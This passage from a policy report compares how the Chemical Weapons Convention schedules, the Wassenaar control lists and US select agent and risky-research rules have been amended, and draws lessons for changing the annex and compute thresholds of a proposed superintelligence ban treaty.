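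Russia made its own five-part proposal. Two parts covered a handful of molecules from the same families, and a third covered a single Novichok of a different type. The fourth covered carbamates, unrelated nerve agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The fifth covered a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks. The Director-General found that this group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council rejected the whole proposal largely for that reason. Russia objected to the Council's support for the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to its rejection of the Russian one, so both proposals went to the Conference.

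| Step | Time limit | Joint proposal | Russian proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | None | 16 October 2018 | 29 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days | 14 January 2019: adopt | 25 February 2019: reject |
| Objection | 90 days | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
| Conference's decision | Next session | 27 November 2019: adopted | 27 November 2019: adopted without the fifth part |
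| Entry into force | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. It could have taken effect in October 2019 if nobody had objected, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. The change came 826 days after the Salisbury attack and more than twenty years after Western governments first knew about the agents. The longer delay was mostly because those governments preferred secrecy to listing, and no amendment procedure can shorten that kind of delay.

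National law may add further delay. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada, eight months after the general effective date, although Canada had co-sponsored one of them.

### Why the members could agree

The members adopted both proposals by consensus while they were bitterly divided over chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury. Russia had asked to merge the texts, but the sponsors of the joint proposal insisted on separate decisions. In September 2019 Russia dropped the fifth part of its proposal. The OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia's modified text took account of the Director-General's evaluation. The experts had no vote, but their finding gave Russia a technical reason to concede.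 The Conference then approved both proposals with a single stroke of the gavel, but kept each side's text separate.

Neither decision contained an accusation. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) mentions the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, but not who carried them out, and OPCW documents generally did not use the word "Novichok". Russia could support the listing without admitting that it had ever made the chemicals.

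Members also gave up little by agreeing. Using these agents as weapons was already illegal, and the advisory board reportedly found no peaceful uses for them, so few companies had anything to lose. Members did not have to declare facilities that they had already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Russia would probably have gained little by opposing the joint proposal, because two-thirds of the Conference could have adopted it anyway.

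An expert body that lowered a compute threshold would have fewer of these advantages. The change would make some planned training runs illegal, and companies that had already bought chips for those runs would have a strong reason to fight it.

### What the new list missed

In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. The OPCW found that its molecule combined features of the newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* explains that the new entries mostly covered agents with a chemical branch called amidine, while this one apparently had a different branch, guanidine. Four months before the poisoning, the specialists Costanzi and Koblentz had recommended listing two whole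 families with guanidine branches, but they had no way to put a proposal before the members.

The members do not seem to have amended the schedules since, although the evidence is thin. The 25 latest entries in the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*, an incomplete catalogue, date from September to November 2026 and include no proposal to change the schedules.

The general purpose criterion covered the agent anyway. The criterion also proved useful after Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, five European governments announced that he had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s. They hoped it would lead to new painkillers but gave up because the safe dose was too hard to control. Russia called the accusation absurd and argued that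 epibatidine falls outside the treaty, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*.

The Director-General replied to the five governments on 2 March that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. That answer took 16 days, while listing the Novichoks took 600. A general ban can cover a new weapon immediately, but it does not necessarily give anyone the power to prove a violation. The answer did not establish who had killed Navalny, and the Director-General left the matter to the member states. After the 2020 poisoning, Britain and 44 other members had used the treaty's procedure to question Russia. In Kelle's account, Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not address their questions.

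Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, but still considers the schedules useful for verification. Without them, inspectors would have to ask what each chemical was for, and governments can argue about that for years.

### Changing the ban by interpreting it

The members can also change how the treaty applies without changing its text or schedules. In October 2002, Russian special forces ended a siege at a Moscow theatre by releasing an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Because the treaty allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, governments could disagree about whether it allowed this use.

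On 1 December 2021, the Conference decided that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The decision relied heavily on the Scientific Advisory Board, which had found that an aerosol spreads unevenly, that people react to it differently and that it has to work fast. Together, these factors can leave very little margin between a dose that incapacitates and one that kills. The board had also concluded that these chemicals are not riot control agents, whose effects are temporary and usually limited to irritation of the senses.

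Fifty-two states co-sponsored the decision (OPCW, 2021), but it was far more divisive than the Novichok amendment. The Conference adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against it. If its sponsors had proposed the same rule as an amendment to Article II, one negative vote would have defeated it. Supporters could describe the decision as clarifying words already in the treaty, while opponents could see it as effectively amending them. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, said the decision was contrary to the Convention.

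Shulgin also complained, according to TASS, that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, even though about 10,000 such substances are used in farming, medicine and other fields. This exaggerates the difficulty, because the decision concerns only aerosols used for law enforcement and does not restrict farming or medical uses. But leaving out a list made the sponsors' decision somewhat less certain in law as well as broader, because a police force cannot look up whether a particular chemical acts mainly on the central nervous system.

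The decision allows for its own revision. It describes the understanding as based on the current state of science, and requests that the advisory board keep reviewing the subject and report to the members at least for each of their periodic review conferences. Parties to an AI treaty could use a similar decision to settle whether a new training technique falls under the general ban. They would then have to decide whether a majority may bind states that disagree, and the 2021 vote did little to ease the dispute over that question.

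### What an AI annex would list instead of molecules

Chemists can specify a molecule by its structure, so laboratories can compare a sample with an entry in Schedule 1 and repeat the analysis if they disagree. Even the broad Novichok families have a formula that determines which molecules belong. Kelle warns that officials without chemical training find such formulas hard to apply, but they can ask a chemist and expect a definite answer.

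AI has no equivalent that works as well. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, identify it exactly, but nobody can yet reliably determine its abilities from them, and further training can change those abilities. The usual alternatives are capability tests, whose results vary with the testing conditions, and training compute, which is only a proxy for ability.

A molecule's toxicity also stays the same, so the entry for VX is as correct today as it was in 1997, and the 2019 decisions only had to add chemicals to Schedule 1. A chemical list becomes incomplete with age, but a compute threshold becomes wrong even for the activities it already covers as training methods improve. The fact that the schedules have been amended only once since 1997 is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI annex would need to change.

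Quantity is weaker evidence of intent in AI than in chemical weapons. A state has no plausible peaceful explanation for holding a tonne of nerve agent, but a company with an enormous training run may well want a better commercial product. Scher and colleagues' draft presumes intent instead of leaving inspectors to infer it from the facts, as chemical inspectors can.

Copying the general purpose criterion word for word would defeat an AI ban. Article II exempts chemicals intended for industry, research or medicine, and AI companies could claim all three purposes. A chemical becomes a weapon because of its intended use, but a superintelligence built to cure diseases could be as dangerous as one built for war. A more useful test would be which abilities a developer was trying to create, whatever it wanted them for. Inspectors could look for evidence in the developer's training data, the tasks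 it rewarded and its internal plans. ControlAI's British draft comes closest to this approach, since it covers activities designed to improve a precursor skill.

The Convention's members were also able to learn from a violation. The Salisbury attack gave laboratories a sample to analyse and governments a reason to act, and the regime survived it. A body responsible for a superintelligence ban would have to persuade governments to tighten the annex using evidence from weaker systems, before anything comparable to Salisbury happened.

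## The Wassenaar Arrangement: control lists changed only by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum of 42 states, including Russia, that keeps shared lists of weapons and sensitive technologies for export control. Every change to the lists needs every member's consent, so Russia can block an addition outright. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it could only delay the listing of Novichoks, because two-thirds of the members could have outvoted it. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has blocked several additions to the Wassenaar lists, and other members have adopted them outside the forum.

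### A shared list without a treaty

Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement in 1996. It replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had restricted sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us*, members control exports of everything on two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for military items such as tanks and missiles. The dual-use list covers civilian goods and technologies with military uses, including electronics, computers and lasers. China has never applied to join, according to a diplomat cited in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), and its admission would also require consensus.

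The Arrangement is not legally binding. Each government decides whether to license a sale, and one member may approve a sale that another has refused. In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered a machine from the Dutch company ASML to make cutting-edge chips. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but the licence was for the Dutch government to decide, so the United States reportedly had to lobby it to refuse.

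Putting an item on a Wassenaar control list usually means only that exporters must ask permission to ship it, so members give up less by agreeing to list an item than by agreeing to ban it.

### From a proposal in March to national law

Only member states can propose changes, although the idea often comes from a company or a defence ministry. *Revising Export Control Lists* (2018) describes the process as it worked in the early 2010s. The proposing state explains why the item matters militarily, whether countries outside the Arrangement also supply it, and whether governments can control it in practice. States submit proposals in early March. An Experts Group discusses them for two weeks in June, and smaller technical groups negotiate over the summer. If the experts agree in the autumn, the text goes to the Plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually in December.

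The experts handled about 60 proposals in an average year. Under an unwritten rule, a proposal that had failed for three years could not be discussed again until somebody reformulated it. Delegations often wanted a control written to suit their own industries, so commercial interests also influenced the technical talks. Several states had also vetoed every change in a given year to make a broader political point. Russia's recent conduct therefore exploits a weakness that members already knew about.

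Under Wassenaar's guidelines, drafters should define dual-use items by measurable characteristics and avoid controls that depend on the buyer's purpose. This is almost the reverse of the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exporters can check a product against a numerical threshold more easily than they can establish a customer's intentions, but manufacturers can design products to fall just below the threshold.

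Some entries carry a "validity note", which makes them expire unless members renew them. Members have used these notes when they needed a text quickly and had not fully studied its effects. An expiry date is a sensible precaution against a badly drafted threshold, but because renewal requires consensus, it also lets a single government end a control by objecting.

After the Plenary, members must put the changes into their own law. Some simply apply the Wassenaar lists, while others need almost a year or longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, finished adopting the December 2021 decisions in February 2023, according to its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The European Union's update for the 2024 decisions took effect on 15 November 2025. A proposal submitted in March 2024 and accepted at the first attempt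 would therefore have become EU law about 20 months later.

### The "intrusion software" entry

In December 2013 the members added controls on intrusion software to the dual-use list. Supporters wanted to restrict spyware such as FinFisher, which repressive governments could use against their critics. The entry was meant to cover the software needed to run such spyware, and the technology for developing it.

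People who defend computers rely on much of the same technology. A security product may "hook" into a system, altering its code to watch for attacks. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a proof of concept, a small program that shows how an attacker could exploit it. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec, FireEye and other security companies thought the definition broad enough to cover their products. The control on development technology would also have covered many proofs of concept. An American researcher who found a flaw in a German company's software might have needed an export licence before showing the company how to reproduce it.

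Microsoft attributed the lack of debate before the 2013 vote largely to the Arrangement's confidentiality rules. The company had a commercial interest in looser controls, but independent researchers raised similar objections. The members had specialists available, but apparently too few outsiders had the opportunity to test the wording against their daily work.

That opportunity came in May 2015, when the United States published a draft of its national rule. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* recounts that after the first complaints, officials issued 32 answers to frequently asked questions, which provoked more complaints. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal, and in 2016 Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry representatives that the United States would not implement the entry and would seek changes at Wassenaar.

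An attempt to renegotiate the entry failed in December 2016. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, had joined the technical talks that June with Iain Mulholland, and she describes their role in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. In December 2017 the members exempted the cross-border sharing needed to disclose vulnerabilities and respond to cyberattacks. CyberScoop reported that officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the change.

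The participating states took four years to correct the faulty entry after adopting it, and about two and a half after the American draft made the problem widely known. Because any change required consensus, the faulty entry was as hard to change as a good one would have been. The United States avoided the damage in the meantime only because it was free not to implement the entry. If a superintelligence treaty made its annex automatically binding, a similar mistake could expose researchers to prosecution for years.

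An AI annex that restricted skill at cyberattack, as ControlAI's British draft would, could make the same mistake with models that programmers use to find bugs. The 2017 revision dealt with the overlap between attack and defence by exempting particular activities. Such exemptions make the law depend partly on what people are doing, although Wassenaar's lists generally define items by their technical characteristics, and a dishonest developer could describe its work as defensive.

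### What members adopted after the invasion

The Plenary's chair publishes a short account of each year's decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), which covers the first Plenary after the invasion, and its successors for 2023, 2024 and 2025 show that the lists kept changing:

| Plenary | New controls mentioned | Examples of entries updated, clarified or removed |
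|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | High-performance computers, lasers, satellite navigation jammers |
| 2023 | Equipment for producing certain electronic components | High-performance electronics, sonar, encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft; technology for making metal alloy powders | Directed energy weapons, materials for semiconductor manufacturing |
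| 2025 | None | Lasers, cameras and parachutes updated; some temperature sensors and underwater lights removed |

Just before the Plenary due in December 2026, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* still showed the version agreed in December 2025 as current.

These statements do not mention rejected proposals, and the members deliberate in secret, so outsiders cannot count the vetoes. Other official evidence identifies Russia as the main obstacle. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that in 2025 a Russian veto stopped several additions while smaller updates continued.

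The deadlock was therefore selective, but it affected some of the fastest-changing technologies. Western governments went on to control quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, among other items, without Wassenaar. Agreement on items such as parachutes or underwater lights did little to make up for the deadlock on these technologies. A superintelligence annex could fail in the same way if its members amended minor entries every year but one member blocked any change to the compute limit.

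The other members cannot remove Russia either. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure. Expelling a member would require a unanimous decision, including Russia's vote.

### Matching controls without a common vote

In early 2024, members began adopting plurilateral controls, which are matching national controls agreed among like-minded states. France restricted exports of quantum computing and advanced semiconductor technology in February. Britain followed in March and Canada in June, and by early October the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway had also introduced new controls. CSIS says that adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years.

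The American rule took effect on 6 September 2024. It covers quantum computers and their components, chipmaking equipment, metal 3D-printing equipment, and technology for a type of transistor used in high-performance chips. Exporters need a licence to send these items anywhere, unless an exception applies. The most important exception, Implemented Export Controls, lets them ship an item without applying for a licence if the destination country has an equivalent control on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) presents this as a way to reward countries that adopt matching rules.

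When CSIS assessed the scheme later in 2024, eleven countries qualified, including Japan, Australia and nine in Europe. The exception covered 24 technologies, but not every country qualified for each one. The United States kept the common list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) notes that American law requires the government to seek multilateral controls on the same technologies. The new entries have their own number series so that exporters can distinguish them from entries agreed in multilateral forums.

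The EU had a harder legal problem because its dual-use regulation lets the Commission update the common list by delegated act only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes or treaties. A Russian veto at Wassenaar could therefore also keep an item off the EU's list. In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient even though the Arrangement had not added the items to its own list.

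The Commission adopted the update on 8 September 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had two months to object, and the new list took effect in November. It included quantum computers, advanced chips and semiconductor equipment. The Commission used the same approach again in 2026 to add items such as equipment for inspecting chipmaking masks (The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026)). That update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026).

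### The price of going around a veto

The plurilateral route was fast for individual countries but much slower for the EU as a whole. The common EU list took effect about 21 months after France introduced its controls, roughly as long as an uncontested Wassenaar proposal takes to become EU law. In the meantime, goods could move freely from an EU country that controlled them to one that did not, and be exported from there. The Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork" of national rules and of "forum shopping", according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

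Coverage also suffered, because the American exception initially recognised eleven countries, while Wassenaar has 42 members, including India and Turkey. Among non-members, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls, and China has drawn on Wassenaar's lists. György Molnár, who heads the Arrangement's secretariat, calls the lists "a public good" in *General Debate Statement* (2026). Governments may be less willing to copy a list that a few allies wrote for their own strategic purposes. China's foreign ministry has already accused some countries of trying to turn the existing regimes into a new COCOM.

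Acting quickly also weakened public scrutiny. The United States put its 2024 rule into force immediately and accepted comments for 60 days afterward. In 2015 it had asked for comments first, and commenters pointed out the flaws in the intrusion software entry. Immediate controls make sense when exporters might rush to ship goods before a deadline, but companies then have to comply with any drafting errors until officials correct them.

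The EU's additions to its control list had more democratic backing than a confidential Wassenaar decision, because the governments of all 27 member states supported them and the elected Parliament could have rejected them. But the regulation ties the Commission's power to commitments made in international regimes. A company that lost a sale could argue that a promise among EU governments does not become a Wassenaar commitment merely because they all belong to Wassenaar. Legislators could avoid that argument by stating in the original law what happens when the international body cannot agree.

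### An annex that rivals must agree on

A superintelligence treaty would probably need both the United States and China, and each would want protection against being outvoted, such as the veto in MIRI's draft. The Wassenaar record suggests that with such a veto, disputes unrelated to AI could block changes to the annex. For example, a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could prevent a lower compute limit even if American and Chinese specialists both thought it necessary.

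Plurilateral controls would be only a partial remedy. They work for exports when the participating countries make most of what outsiders want to buy, but a compute limit restricts what a country does at home. If the United States and its allies halved their limit while China kept the old one, Chinese developers could continue the training runs that the allies considered too dangerous. Superintelligence could then be built in fewer places, but a single successful project outside the allied countries could still harm them.

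They could use the supply of chips to pressure outsiders. Following the American model, countries that adopted the lower limit could buy advanced AI chips without a licence, while others would face restrictions. This would give hesitant governments a practical reason to join, but it would lose force as they found other suppliers. According to The Star, China is already a key producer of semiconductors. Wassenaar's criteria also allow members to relax controls on items that have become widely available. That makes sense for exports, because refusing to sell something achieves little if buyers can get it elsewhere. A superintelligence ban would need the opposite presumption, because a dangerous training method becomes harder to contain as more people obtain it.

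## US lists of dangerous pathogens and experiments kept by agencies

American rules on dangerous pathogens are closer to what a superintelligence ban would have to do than Wassenaar's lists, which mostly govern exports, because they govern what scientists may do in their own laboratories. US agencies can also change these rules without another country's consent. Under an Act of Congress, the government keeps a list of dangerous organisms, and people who possess them without registering can go to prison. Since 2012 it has also issued policies on dangerous kinds of experiments, which it enforces mainly through research grants.

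### The select agent list

In 2002, the year after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, Congress passed a bioterrorism preparedness law. It requires the Department of Health and Human Services to regulate biological agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and the Department of Agriculture to do the same for threats to animals and plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps the health list, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) keeps the agricultural one. The listed organisms and toxins are called select agents. The two agencies share responsibility for those that threaten both people and livestock, such as Nipah virus.

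Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must register. Knowingly possessing one without the required registration is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison. When an agency adds an organism to the list, it therefore expands what counts as a crime without a vote in Congress, within whatever limits the Constitution places on such delegation.

For the health list, Congress requires the agencies to consider how exposure to an agent affects people, how contagious it is, and what treatments and vaccines exist, and lets them add other criteria. The agricultural criteria are similar, as APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) explains, but Congress added another in 2018. The Secretary of Agriculture must now consider whether the harm to disease research from listing an agent would outweigh the risk of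 leaving it off. An AI annex could use the same test, because a rule against training dangerous systems may also stop people from studying how to control them.

Groups of specialists from several agencies review the entries and recommend changes, and the Secretary decides. The law requires the department to review and republish its list every two years. For an ordinary change, the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and answers them in a final rule.

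### One addition and one removal

In November 2021 CDC added to its list of select agents the chimeric viruses that scientists would make by inserting genetic material from the original SARS virus into SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. No laboratory had registered one. CDC warned in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) that a chimera might spread as easily as SARS-CoV-2 and be as harmful as SARS. The original SARS virus was already a select agent. SARS-CoV-2 was not, although it had killed at least 723,205 people in the United States by mid-October 2021. Millions of people were carrying it, so requiring everyone who possessed it to register would have made little sense.

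CDC skipped the usual comment period under an exception for cases where advance notice would be impracticable or against the public interest. It argued that nobody was overseeing these experiments and that it could not predict how infectious the resulting chimeras would be. It also made creating a chimera a "restricted experiment", which requires CDC's prior approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *What's New* (2021).

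In March 2020, APHIS asked for views on removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that cause disease in cattle, bison and people, from the list. It completed the removal almost five years later.

| Step | SARS chimeras added | *Brucella* species removed |
|---|---|---|
| First request for comments | 17 November 2021, with the rule itself | 17 March 2020 |
| Formal proposal | None | 30 January 2024 |
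| Change in force | 17 November 2021 | 16 January 2025 |
| Deadline for holders to register | 15 February 2022 | Not applicable |
| Final rule | 3 March 2023 | 17 December 2024 |

APHIS counted 44 comments in favour of removing all three species, another 11 in favour of removing *Brucella abortus*, and two against removing one or more of the species. The agency had combined the removal with many revisions to laboratory rules. Those revisions drew legal and practical objections, and the final rule dealt only with the list. The pandemic may explain part of the delay, but legislators could avoid the rest by changing an annex separately from the procedures around it.

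The two-year rule did little to speed up the process. APHIS notes that it began the review within two years of finishing the previous one, but the law sets no comparable penalty for finishing late. A duty to review an AI threshold every six months could be equally weak if the expert body only had to start on time.

CDC could act quickly on the chimeras partly because few people objected to the rule. By May 2022, CDC had received three comments, and no laboratory had asked to add the viruses to its registration, according to slides from CDC (2022). AI companies would be much more likely to challenge a lower compute threshold in court.

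The agencies have also been slow to add organisms. SARS spread around the world in 2003, but CDC did not list the virus until October 2012, when it also added the recently discovered Lujo and Chapare viruses. Akst reported concern at the time that the listing could hamper research (*Cranking Up Biosecurity*). The 2012 revision also created a stricter "Tier 1" for 13 agents, chosen partly for their ability to cause mass casualties (*Select Agent Program*, an encyclopedia entry). Such tiers let an agency tighten the rules for only the most dangerous agents.

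### From organisms to kinds of experiment

The select agent list controls who holds an organism, but the danger may come from what they do with it. In 2011 scientists announced they had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers then voluntarily stopped such work until early 2013 while governments considered new rules.

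In March 2012 the US government adopted a policy on dual use research of concern (DURC), which is research whose results somebody could misuse to cause serious harm. The policy required a review of a federally funded experiment only if the experiment involved one of 15 listed agents and belonged to one of seven types. The types were defined by effects, such as making an agent more harmful, more resistant to treatment or easier to spread. The SARS virus was not among the 15 agents, so an experiment to make it more contagious would not have required a review under the policy.

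A framework adopted in 2017 dealt with this gap for the most worrying work. It covered experiments expected to enhance any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make many of them seriously ill. It did not name pathogens, so reviewers had to predict spread and severity for an organism that might not exist yet.

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the two approaches. Category 1 of its policy covered a longer list of agents and nine types of experimental outcome. Category 2 covered work expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), a pathogen that scientists have made more transmissible or more dangerous and that could cause a pandemic. Universities and funders reviewed both categories, but Category 2 work also needed review by the federal department. The policy was narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to Science's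 *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was in many ways much clearer and more specific than the old guidance. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, and they took 441 days to do so.

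### A definition without a list

The replacement, the US Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. Its seven forbidden outcomes are almost the same as the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy, but it no longer lists agents. The new definition covers any microorganism or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment, as well as mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Experiments that once needed a review can now lose all federal funding.

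The seven outcomes alone would cover a lot of ordinary microbiology, so the policy applies only to research that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

Suppose a scientist wants to expose tuberculosis bacteria to a new antibiotic to learn how they become resistant. Resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so the scientist must judge whether the resistant strain could have such consequences. If so, the government will not fund the work. If the answer is uncertain, a university committee of at least five experts helps write a risk assessment, and a new independent board aims to advise the funder within 90 days. A scientist who decides that the rule does not apply must confirm this in writing, and the board may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year. A researcher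 who breaks the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The risk assessment relies on expert judgment rather than calculation. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely, and the experts decide which outcomes those are.

The US government suspended 40 research projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute over the new US rules. Critics in the report pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work involved antibodies with no direct connection to a pathogen. The suspensions show how widely officials applied an interim definition while they wrote the permanent one. The interim definition,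 reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), included research that enhances a pathogen's ability to cause disease or increases its transmissibility.

Lipsitch viewed the new policy less favourably than the 2024 one. He thought officials could apply it too permissively or too restrictively (Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). His criticism carries weight because he supports strict controls. The American Society for Microbiology, whose members do the research, objected that the broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

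### What is in force in late 2026

The 2026 policy replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but the government has not yet fully put it into practice. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until NIH issued its own requirements. The government also had to set up the independent board before lifting the suspension.

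The US government's policy gives two deadlines for agencies' guidance, 180 days in its introduction and 120 days in its implementation section. The shorter period ended on 17 November 2026. Harvard Medical School's tracker of rule changes, *Immediate*, still listed the NIH pause as continuing in a version with entries up to 16 November. By then, researchers whose work officials flagged in 2025 had waited well over a year to learn whether it was forbidden.

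The select agent rules remained in force throughout, because an executive policy cannot override the 2002 Act. Officials can still change the list, but they must follow the procedure Congress set and justify each change by its criteria. Congress had also ordered reviews of the policies on risky experiments, but it left the content of those policies largely to the White House, so a new president could sign an order to replace them.

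The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted tighter controls, but universities still had to prepare for one set of categories and then learn another. An AI regime could change much more sharply if one government wanted to ban superintelligence and the next wanted to build it first.

A policy enforced through grants also doesn't cover researchers who don't need them. In 2022 Boston University said that federal rules did not apply to a controversial coronavirus study there because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy extends some duties to privately funded work at universities that receive federal money, but it acknowledges that stopping all such research would require legislation. AI companies pay for most of their own research, so an AI ban enforced through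 grants would not cover the main developers.

### What the controls cost research

The best-known study of the select agent rules is *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, which Dias and colleagues published in 2010. They examined scientific papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus from before and after the 2002 law. They counted papers and authors, mapped which organisations worked together, and compared output with US research funding. As a control, they also followed authors who studied *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent.

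The select agent field grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between organisations. But authors also joined and left the field at a higher rate, a change that Dias and colleagues did not find among the *Klebsiella* researchers. The research cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold.

This does not show that the rules alone made research two to five times as expensive. The government greatly increased biodefence spending after the anthrax letters, and some of that money went into laboratories and equipment that would take years to lead to papers. The extra money could also have offset a decline in research caused by the rules. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare this field with one that received similar new funding but no new rules. The study also cannot show whether the controls prevented any thefts or accidents.

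CDC's estimates suggest that the cost falls mainly on laboratories registering for the first time. In 2021 CDC calculated that a laboratory already in the system would spend about $67 to add the SARS chimeras to its registration. A medium-sized laboratory registering for the first time would spend about $79,000 in the first year, with a range from $41,087 to $936,528. These figures come from a 2005 estimate adjusted for inflation, so they are weak evidence of what laboratories actually paid. If an AI regime had similar costs, a large company could afford them more easily than a university group studying safety.

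Supporters of removing *Brucella* from the list argued that the rules had held back research on vaccines for wildlife, and APHIS (2024) predicted that the removal would greatly advance work on vaccines and diagnostics. Researchers could measure the effect of the rules by comparing research output on *Brucella* before and after January 2025 with output on similar bacteria that stayed on the list. This would isolate the effect better than a comparison across 2002, when funding and the law changed at the same time.

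### Naming methods or judging effects

The SARS virus was added to the select agent list nine years after the outbreak, which supports the warning that lists of named things leave out new ones. The SARS chimeras are a partial exception, because CDC described a family of viruses by how they would be made and required approval before anyone made them. An AI expert body could likewise restrict a combination of training methods before a company tried it. But it would have to foresee the combination, and AI developers often discover by experiment which methods work.

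A definition based on effects covers unforeseen methods, but somebody must then judge each project. The same would be true of the research controls in MIRI's draft treaty. The American board's 90-day target might be tolerable for a grant that lasts several years, but an AI company may run many experiments in a week. A regulator would therefore have to approve whole research programmes or audit companies' classifications of their own work.

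The United States also attaches different penalties to the two kinds of definition. Unregistered possession of an organism on the published list can lead to prison, while the usual penalty under the vaguer definition of dangerous research is loss of funding. ControlAI's British draft threatens life imprisonment under a test that also depends on expert opinion. The American rules on pathogens offer no precedent for such a severe punishment under a definition that leaves so much to judgement.

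## Compute thresholds in AI law and the powers to change them

Some AI laws already contain compute thresholds like those in the draft bans and specify who may change them. These laws are more relevant evidence than the rules on chemicals or pathogens because they use the same measure, but they are only a few years old. They also impose duties on developers of models above the threshold, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, rather than banning those models. In the first two years of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission did not use its power to change the Act's threshold. American lawmakers have mostly kept the power to change thresholds for themselves.

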